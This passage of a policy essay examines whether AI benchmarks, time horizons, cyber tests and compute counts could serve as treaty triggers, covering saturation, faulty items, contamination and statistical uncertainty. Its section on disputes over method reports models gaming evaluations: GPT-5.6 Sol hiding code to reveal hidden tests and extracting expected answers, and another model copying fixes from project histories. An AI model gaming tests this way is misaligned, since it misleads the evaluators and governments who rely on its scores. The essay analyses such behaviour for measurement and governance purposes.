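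The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Epoch normally scores models on the 41 that are private. Astra's result matches 40 correct answers out of 41. A model that fails one such problem in 20 would have about a 39 per cent chance of doing at least that well, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a model that fails one in a thousand.

METR's time horizons have a ceiling too. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the model's 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This works well only if the suite has enough tasks that are too long for the model. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are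 unreliable. The results also become more sensitive to analysts' choices as the suite saturates, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

A treaty with a threshold of 40 hours would need new tasks. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that it had to build much longer ones. But it times most tasks by paying skilled people to do them, and a 40-hour task would take each person a full working week.

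Tests of dangerous capabilities have also become saturated. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of autonomy, so the tests could no longer help rule out the level of autonomy that its safety policy calls ASL-4, according to a passage quoted in *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that the same model solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each, and that Anthropic said it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most published multiple-choice tests in biology saturated quickly, with models clearly outscoring experts, though the Virology Capabilities Test was an exception.

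Anthropic's wording is careful, since a test that can't rule out a capability doesn't prove that the model has it. A panel with only saturated tests could therefore neither find a crossing nor clear the model. In that case the treaty could require a harder test within 60 days. Karnofsky's presumption would rarely apply, because most saturated tests are much easier than his limit evals.

The testing company Irregular has a harder test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite. On an older Irregular suite, it solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. A second threshold could use the Elite level, but the drafters should first check the difficulty labels, since Astra did better on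 Hard than on Medium.

### Faulty items can move a score either way

Some tests also contain many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and checks each fix automatically. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, three to each task, and kept 500. In 2026 it re-examined 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task.

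According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent) had serious faults. The most common fault was an automatic check that required details the task never mentioned. One check looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other checks tested for features that the task description had left out. Faults like these make models look weaker than they are. Even if the other 418 tasks were sound, a model that solved all of them and no others would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was then 80.9 per cent, and slow progress at that level could easily have looked like a limit on the models' ability.

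OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. Careful reviewers can evidently disagree about which items are faulty, and two governments would have more reason to do so.

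Some faults in SWE-bench Pro also raised scores. For 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the checks were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, but the best model had passed 587 (80.3 per cent), so at least 105 of the tasks it passed were broken. Weak checks can explain at most 69 of those passes. The rest may come from good guesses or from knowledge of the answers.

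FrontierMath's faults mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI's audit used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports the audit's results for all four tiers.

| Test | What the auditors checked | Faulty items | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | about 82 | lower |
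| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks by filter, 286 of them in depth | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | some lower, some higher |
| FrontierMath | 350 problems | 147 (135 corrected, 12 removed) | mostly lower |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after FrontierMath was corrected, scores were higher across the board but models ranked in much the same order. If a treaty had set a threshold on the test, a model could have crossed it on 12 June 2026 because mathematicians had repaired the answer key. The treaty should therefore specify whether a corrected test applies to models the panel has already tested, and from what date.

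### How certainly testers can detect contamination

The most direct check for contamination is to ask the model for the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's reference number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and its solution. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

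Word-for-word recall of something this specific is close to proof that the model has seen it. Recall doesn't show how much the score depends on that exposure, and a model that recalls nothing may still have benefited, as a student can from seeing an exam without memorising it.

Testers can also check for contamination with tasks that are almost impossible to solve without having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. Treaty testers could plant tasks with an arbitrary requirement that appears only in the answer key. A model that keeps meeting such requirements has almost certainly seen the key.

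Testers can also compare a model's scores on items its developer could have seen with its scores on items the developer could not have seen. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, but Epoch AI holds some problems back. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the accessible problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42 per cent of the held-back problems. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the accessible problems and 55 per cent of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

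That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI, but it mainly shows how weak the check is. With 28 accessible problems and 20 held back, even a 30-point gap could be due to chance. Testers would need roughly 390 items in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 10-point gap, but the treaty in the example has only twenty networks.

Models can also look up answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on the test came from finding the fix rather than working it out. When Cursor blocked the routes the model had used to find fixes, its score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent,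 according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026).

A panel that excluded every copied success would have put the score at about 32 per cent, less than half the model's score when it had to do the work itself. Proof that a model cheated on a task is therefore poor evidence that it can't do the task. The panel should block the cheating and run the test again.

New test items give the clearest check for contamination, because a model can't have trained on a vulnerability discovered after its training ended. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen old vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version from 20 that were at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain part of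 the drop, but the new vulnerabilities may also be harder, and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. A government accused of crossing a treaty threshold would probably attribute the whole 61-point drop to contamination, while its rival would probably deny that contamination played any part.

### Tests age faster than treaties change

According to Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), AI took 17 years to match people on a speech recognition test from 2000 and five years on an image recognition test from 2010. He says it now appears difficult to create a durable benchmark. More recently, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months."

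Treaty amendments take longer, even when they go well. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is among the most successful environmental treaties. Its parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added a group of refrigerant gases, in October 2016. The amendment entered into force more than two years later, in January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until October 2022. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to saturated in about half the time the amendment took to enter into force.

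A treaty that prints its test in the main text will therefore probably spend most of its life with an obsolete one.

### Updating the test without renegotiating the treaty

The usual solution is a technical annex. The main text would name the capability and the legal effect, and the annex would contain the test protocol, which the parties could change by a faster procedure than amending the main text. Existing treaties offer several models.

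The Montreal Protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment can tighten the schedule for a chemical that the treaty already controls. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries voting. The change then binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In an AI treaty, adding new network tasks to a test could count as an adjustment, while extending a treaty about cyber attacks to cover help with biological weapons would need an amendment.

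The 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea uses tacit acceptance, under which a government accepts a change by not objecting. Most changes to its technical rules take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping, object beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If its Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change passes. If any party objects, all the parties decide together, including on whether the change is really technical.

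Changes to a test's harness or tasks would cause trouble in an AI treaty that uses the test's scores as a trigger. The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 gave Astra scores 37 points apart, so replacing one with the other could move a model across the threshold. Harder tasks would effectively raise the threshold, even if the number in the treaty stayed the same.

The parties could limit this by running the old and new tests on the same models. METR did something similar when it expanded its test suite, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the trends from both versions since 2023, the period they both cover. The parties could then set the new threshold so that models keep their earlier status. This works only while some models still score in the middle range on both tests, so the update should begin when the best model reaches perhaps 70 per cent.

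Majority voting doesn't work between two parties, and under tacit acceptance either could object. A government whose company is about to cross the second threshold would have good reason to keep the saturated test. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a series of harder tests when they sign, with the next one taking effect automatically once any model scores above 80 per cent on the current one. The naval treaty of 1936 similarly included a larger gun calibre that would apply if Japan refused the smaller one. But nobody can write tests many years ahead for abilities that no model yet has, so the series would only delay the problem.

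### Secret tests

If the annex is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Many testers therefore keep their items private. METR requires outside providers that run a model on its private tasks to retain none of the data. MLCommons, an industry consortium, mixes public and private prompts in its safety test to prevent gaming, according to *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission.

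Keeping tests secret is a serious problem in a treaty, because a state that had to suspend a model's training could not see the evidence for the suspension or check whether a script had counted half-finished attacks as successes. Some of the checks in SWE-bench Pro made a similar error by accepting incomplete fixes.

Experts wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but 42 per cent of them had errors. According to 量子位, Epoch began its audit after OpenAI found more errors than expected while using the test. OpenAI could find them partly because it had access to most of the problems and many of the solutions. Errors in a test that no developer had seen might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But the same access would also have let a less scrupulous company train on the answers.

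Using a secret test can also reveal it to developers. A model has to read the tasks to attempt them, so if it runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record the tasks. A secret test can then be used only once per developer, unless the panel runs the model on its own machines, which requires the developer to hand over the weights.

One compromise is to keep the tasks secret until a dispute. Before testing, the panel would publish a cryptographic hash of the full test set, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a task afterwards. If a government contested a score that showed a crossing, the panel would show that government's experts the tasks and the records of the attempts. The experts could confirm that the panel had not altered the tasks and look for faults in the scoring. The panel would then have to retire the test, so it would need several in reserve. A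 government could contest findings just to use up the reserve, though charging the losing side for a replacement might discourage this.

For some abilities, testers don't need secret answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a successor to the older tiers, a model has to prove or disprove one of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Nobody had a complete solution to leak, and a program called Lean checks the proofs, so anyone with the program can verify a result without trusting the testers. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra scored 3 per cent.

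A cyber test could work in much the same way. If a model breaks into a fully updated copy of some widely used software, both governments can check the result by rerunning the attack on their own copies. The accused government would then have the evidence, but also a working attack that it might prefer to keep. The treaty should therefore require the panel to report the weakness to the software's maker immediately, and to let the two governments rerun the attack only in the panel's laboratory until the maker has fixed it. Biology has no equivalent, because the full demonstration would be a weapon. The panel would still have to rely on secret questions and harmless stand-ins, and the accused government would have to rely on whatever its experts could inspect.

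## Uncertain scores and disputes over method

Even if both governments trust the tasks and hold the same record of every attempt, they may disagree about what a model scored. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

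METR calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

- about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
- about 71 hours if METR leaves the cheating attempts out
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success

If the treaty set its threshold at 24 hours, the model would score less than half of that under METR's usual rule and more than eleven times that if cheating counted, even though nobody disputes what the model did in any attempt.

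Each way of counting cheating attempts has a reasonable defence. Copying the answer to a 20-hour task doesn't show that a model can do 20 hours of work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But real attackers break rules too, and finding a hole in a test environment is a hacking skill, so a panel worried about cyber attacks might not want to score it as zero. The case for leaving the attempts out is that this seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It also probably overstates the model's ability if the model cheats most on tasks it can't otherwise do.

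METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. A treaty panel could weigh such evidence only if the treaty allowed it to look beyond the score. If the score alone were the trigger, the panel would have to pick one of the three figures.

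### How passes and failures become hours

A time horizon is also the product of a statistical model. METR assumes that a model's chance of success *p* on a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours follows a curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. METR's software finds the values of *h* and *b* that best fit the record of passes and failures.

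The curves of recent models are quite flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, but its 80 per cent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a steepness *b* of roughly 0.6. On such a curve, a small change in performance changes the horizon a lot. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50 to 60 per cent and the steepness stayed the same, its horizon would nearly double, to almost 24 hours.

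Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also included a penalty on steep curves. Analysts often use such penalties to keep a fitted curve from following random noise, but METR explains that this one was a mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat, which overstated the 50 per cent horizons of strong models. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. Under a treaty with a 24-hour threshold, a model with a reported horizon between 24 and 30 hours could have dropped below the threshold that day without any new tests.

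Other choices of method are harder to call right or wrong. METR's analyst tried about ten reasonable alternatives to the standard curve, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Using only the private tasks lowered the model's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A rival government might still want them excluded, and under a ten-hour threshold, that choice would decide whether the model had crossed it.

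Under the standard curve, failing easy tasks can raise a model's score. When the analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula makes success on very easy tasks almost certain, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. A developer could therefore bring a model back under a treaty threshold by making it more reliable on very easy tasks.

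The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings from its paid testers fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. The estimates for the longest tasks in the suite are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of the correction.

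### Three ways to read an interval

METR reports a 95 per cent confidence interval with each horizon to express part of this uncertainty. Its software builds many versions of the test by drawing at random from the groups of tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts, with repeats allowed. It calculates a horizon for each version and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95 per cent of intervals made this way contain the true value.

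METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. An expert who believes the true horizon is 10 hours and another who believes it is 50 can both cite this result. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours.

The two governments therefore need a rule for deciding whether an interval counts as crossing the 24-hour threshold. They could count it as a crossing when the best estimate is above 24 hours, when the lower end of the interval is, or when the upper end is.

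| Result | Best estimate above 24 hours? | Lower end above 24 hours? | Upper end above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | no | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out: 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success: over 270 hours | yes | no interval given | yes |
| Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | unclear | no | yes |

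A treaty that requires the lower end of a score's uncertainty range to be above the threshold takes effect only on strong evidence. If only the upper end has to be above it, the treaty takes effect unless the test can rule out a crossing. Using the best estimate makes the risk of error roughly equal in both directions, but this doesn't work with a result like "at least 16 hours", which is a minimum and doesn't show whether the model is above a 24-hour threshold.

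The choice of rule also affects whether a government has reason to test well. If the lower end of the interval decides, a government that wants to avoid a finding against its own company's model would prefer a small, noisy test, because a wider interval lowers that end. If the upper end decides, the same government needs a narrow interval to clear the model, so it has a reason to pay for more tasks and more attempts. This is a strong argument for using the upper end where a finding only requires the parties to meet. Where a finding lets a party leave the treaty, the lower end would be safer, provided that the accused government doesn't control the size of the test.

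The uncertainty interval around an estimate can easily straddle a treaty threshold. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had been improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier pace since October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a treaty set its threshold at a doubling of the pace, the best estimate would fall just short, but the interval would extend from well below the threshold to far above it. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, which was worded as "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

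This estimate also depends partly on which models are counted. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

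### Ten attempts at one network

A plain success rate avoids the problems of curve fitting, but it can be just as uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test very close to the one in the treaty example. In *The Last Ones*, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is exactly the threshold in the treaty example.

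The governments can infer little about the model's true success rate from three successes in ten attempts. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6.7 to 65.2 per cent. A model with the lower rate would still get three or more successes in 2.5 per cent of such tests, and a model with the upper rate would get three or fewer in 2.5 per cent of them. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the chance of three or fewer successes would be about 17 per cent.

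AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result, 26 to 88 per cent, overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, the average of the two results, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about 26 per cent of the time. The newer version also finished a second network that the earlier one had never completed, which is evidence that it was stronger. But if the treaty relied only on *The Last Ones*, a government could fairly say that nobody had shown an improvement.

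GPT-5.5 came even closer to the threshold. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but its later post reports 3 in 10 without explaining the change. Under the example treaty, one extra success would have required a review conference.

The choice between the three rules matters most when the test is small. For a threshold of 30 per cent, these are the fewest successes that would count as a crossing, using exact 95 per cent intervals:

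| Rule | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end above the threshold | 0 | 21 |
| Best estimate at or above the threshold | 3 | 30 |
| Lower end above the threshold | 7 | 40 |

With ten attempts, a model that failed every time would still count as crossing the threshold under the upper-end rule, because ten failures can't rule out a true success rate of 30 per cent. Under the lower-end rule, the newer version of Mythos Preview would not count as crossing it, despite its six successes. Both rules give much more sensible results with a hundred attempts.

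The panel could also get more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed. In its first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Unlike a count of complete takeovers, a step count can distinguish a model that nearly always gets close from one that usually fails early.

More attempts at the same network show how reliably the model can take over that network, but none of these intervals accounts for differences between networks. AISI had only two such networks, and a model might take over one nine times out of ten but never manage another. To learn how the model performs on company networks in general, the panel would need to test it on many different ones, and it should include the differences between them in the uncertainty.

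### Twenty tests a year

The more models a panel tests, the more likely it is to raise at least one false alarm. Suppose the panel tests 20 models a year, all below the threshold, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly placing a model above it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. American seismologists faced the same problem with Soviet nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit.

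A determination would then be weaker evidence than it looks. If one of the 20 models has crossed the threshold and the test always detects such models, the panel can expect one correct finding and 0.95 false ones a year. Nearly half of its findings would be wrong, even though each test is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

These figures are close to a worst case, since a model far below the threshold is much less likely to cross it by chance than one just beneath it. They also depend on governments not choosing which models to test. A government that wanted to get out of the treaty would pick models near the threshold.

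The treaty could require a second, independent test after every positive result. The chance that a model below the threshold tests positive twice would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm in a year would drop from 64 to about 5 per cent. But more models that have crossed the threshold would be missed. If a single test detects 80 per cent of them, requiring two positive results would reduce that to 64 per cent. A second test also doesn't help if both use the same broken scoring script, because their errors are then not independent.

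### Does the test measure the danger?

Governments could argue about the treaty's wording even with a precise result from *The Last Ones*. The article in the example covers an entire attack, from the first break-in to control of the network, but AISI says the attacker already has access to its test networks. These networks also have no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. An accused government could accurately cite that uncertainty in its defense, while its rival accurately cited the finding about weakly defended networks.

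The gap between what a test measures and the real danger is wider for help with biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow it with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

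The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But when the researchers combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at least a little.

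Suppose the treaty set its threshold at a doubling of novices' chances. A government accused of a crossing could point out that:

- the researchers had registered the main comparison in advance, and it showed no benefit
- they chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished
- both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model
- even the pooled estimate was well short of two

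Its rival could answer with facts from the same paper:

- so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success
- the interval extends well above two
- at 21 of 22 recorded steps, more people with AI than without it had got that far
- the participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine

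Experts could disagree about whether AI had a significant effect on success at growing cells, depending on which participants they counted. Among all participants, 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance 5.9 per cent of the time, just above the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the corresponding chance was 2.5 per cent. Including everybody is more cautious, because AI might have affected who kept coming. But people who stopped coming got less practice with the AI, so their results are weaker evidence of how much it can help someone determined.

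Neither government could use the trial to determine how much the models would help a serious weapons programme. The researchers excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. By the time they published it in February 2026, the companies had released stronger models than those in the trial. The trial is still far better evidence about the danger the treaty addresses than a multiple-choice test, because models can beat experts on such a test without anyone doing laboratory work.

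### What more data can settle, and what it can't

More data would narrow some of these disputes. When METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. More attempts on AISI's network would similarly distinguish a true success rate of 10 per cent from one of 50 per cent, and a larger trial could show whether AI doubles a novice's chances. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the trial would need about 320 people in each group. That is roughly four times the size of the original, but two governments could easily afford it.

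Data are hardest to get for long tasks, where a treaty would need them most. Only 5 of METR's 31 long tasks have measured human times, and the times for the rest are estimates. AISI has just six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and it has to cap the computing budget because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

Before anyone runs the test, the governments need to agree how to score cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's, a question METR could not have settled with more data. They also need to agree in advance on the shape of the curve, whether to use a 50 or an 80 per cent success rate, whether unreleased models count, and which participants in a trial to include. Experts may think the agreed rule is slightly wrong, but neither government will have picked it to suit a result. Medical researchers register their analyses in advance for much the same reason, as Hong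 and colleagues did.

A rule fixed in advance can still contain a mistake, like METR's penalty on steep curves. The parties could let the panel correct mistakes for future tests and publish corrected figures for earlier ones, but require a separate decision before a correction reverses a past determination. Otherwise a government could reopen any past determination by finding fault with the software.

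The most stubborn disagreements are about which capability the tests measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, even the lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 11.3 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like OpenAI's that METR's horizons dramatically overstate what AI can do in real research. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had already objected that the tasks are unrealistic because software scores them, few penalise mistakes and none requires dealing with other agents.

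METR has long acknowledged most of these limits. It warns on its website that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and METR (2026) complained in a January note that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

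Even the unit of measurement is open to dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty that responded to every doubling of the time horizon would be triggered by much less progress at short horizons than at long ones.

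Automatically scored tests measure some dangers better than others. A network attack either succeeds or fails, so a test can approximate it fairly closely. Automating AI research also requires choosing which questions to pursue, which is the kind of judgment these tests measure worst. The governments could therefore rely more on a score for network attacks, as long as they first agree whether anyone is defending the network.

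## Measuring compute, a benchmark index or perplexity instead

The two governments could avoid the argument about defended networks by leaving network attacks out of the trigger. Their treaty could instead use the amount of computing that went into a model, the model's combined score on general tests, or how well it predicts text. None of these measures shows that a model is dangerous, but police also enforce speed limits without showing that a driver was about to crash. A treaty could work similarly if both sides can obtain the same number and it roughly tracks the danger.

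### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. As a rule of thumb, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs six operations for every token of training text:

*C* ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens of text takes about 10²⁵ operations. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would finish the training in 29 days.

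Under *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

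Article 52 lets the developer contest the classification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

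The regulator therefore only has to establish how many operations were used in training, and the developer has to show that the model is harmless. Karnofsky's presumption works similarly, but it takes effect only after a model has passed the hardest practicable test, while the European presumption requires no test. A treaty could divide the burden of proof in the same way. A state whose company exceeded the compute threshold would have to suspend training unless it persuaded a neutral body that the model was an exception.

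Two proposed treaties go further and make compute the limit. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would ban the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of compute and start negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. The proposal relies on the link between compute and capability, which lets a treaty stop a dangerous model before anyone has built it.

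The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a more detailed draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU figure, require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. It assumes that the United States and China would lead the agreement without trusting each other, so it uses limits that inspectors can check by tracking AI chips and verifying what they are used for.

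The main advantage of compute over a test score is that it leaves physical evidence. Ten thousand chips use about as much electricity as a small town, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But a count of chips gives only an upper limit on what a state could have trained, since the same chips can run finished models for customers. To find out how the chips were used, inspectors would need usage records or monitoring devices in the data centre.

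A developer can also get more capability from the same number of operations. It could train a huge model out of inspectors' reach, then use it to write the training text for a small one. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate such text, but do not clearly count the compute used to train the model that wrote it. A developer can also use more compute when the model runs, which a cap on training compute would not count. In the AISI experiments, using more compute during testing added almost 12 percentage points in mathematics.

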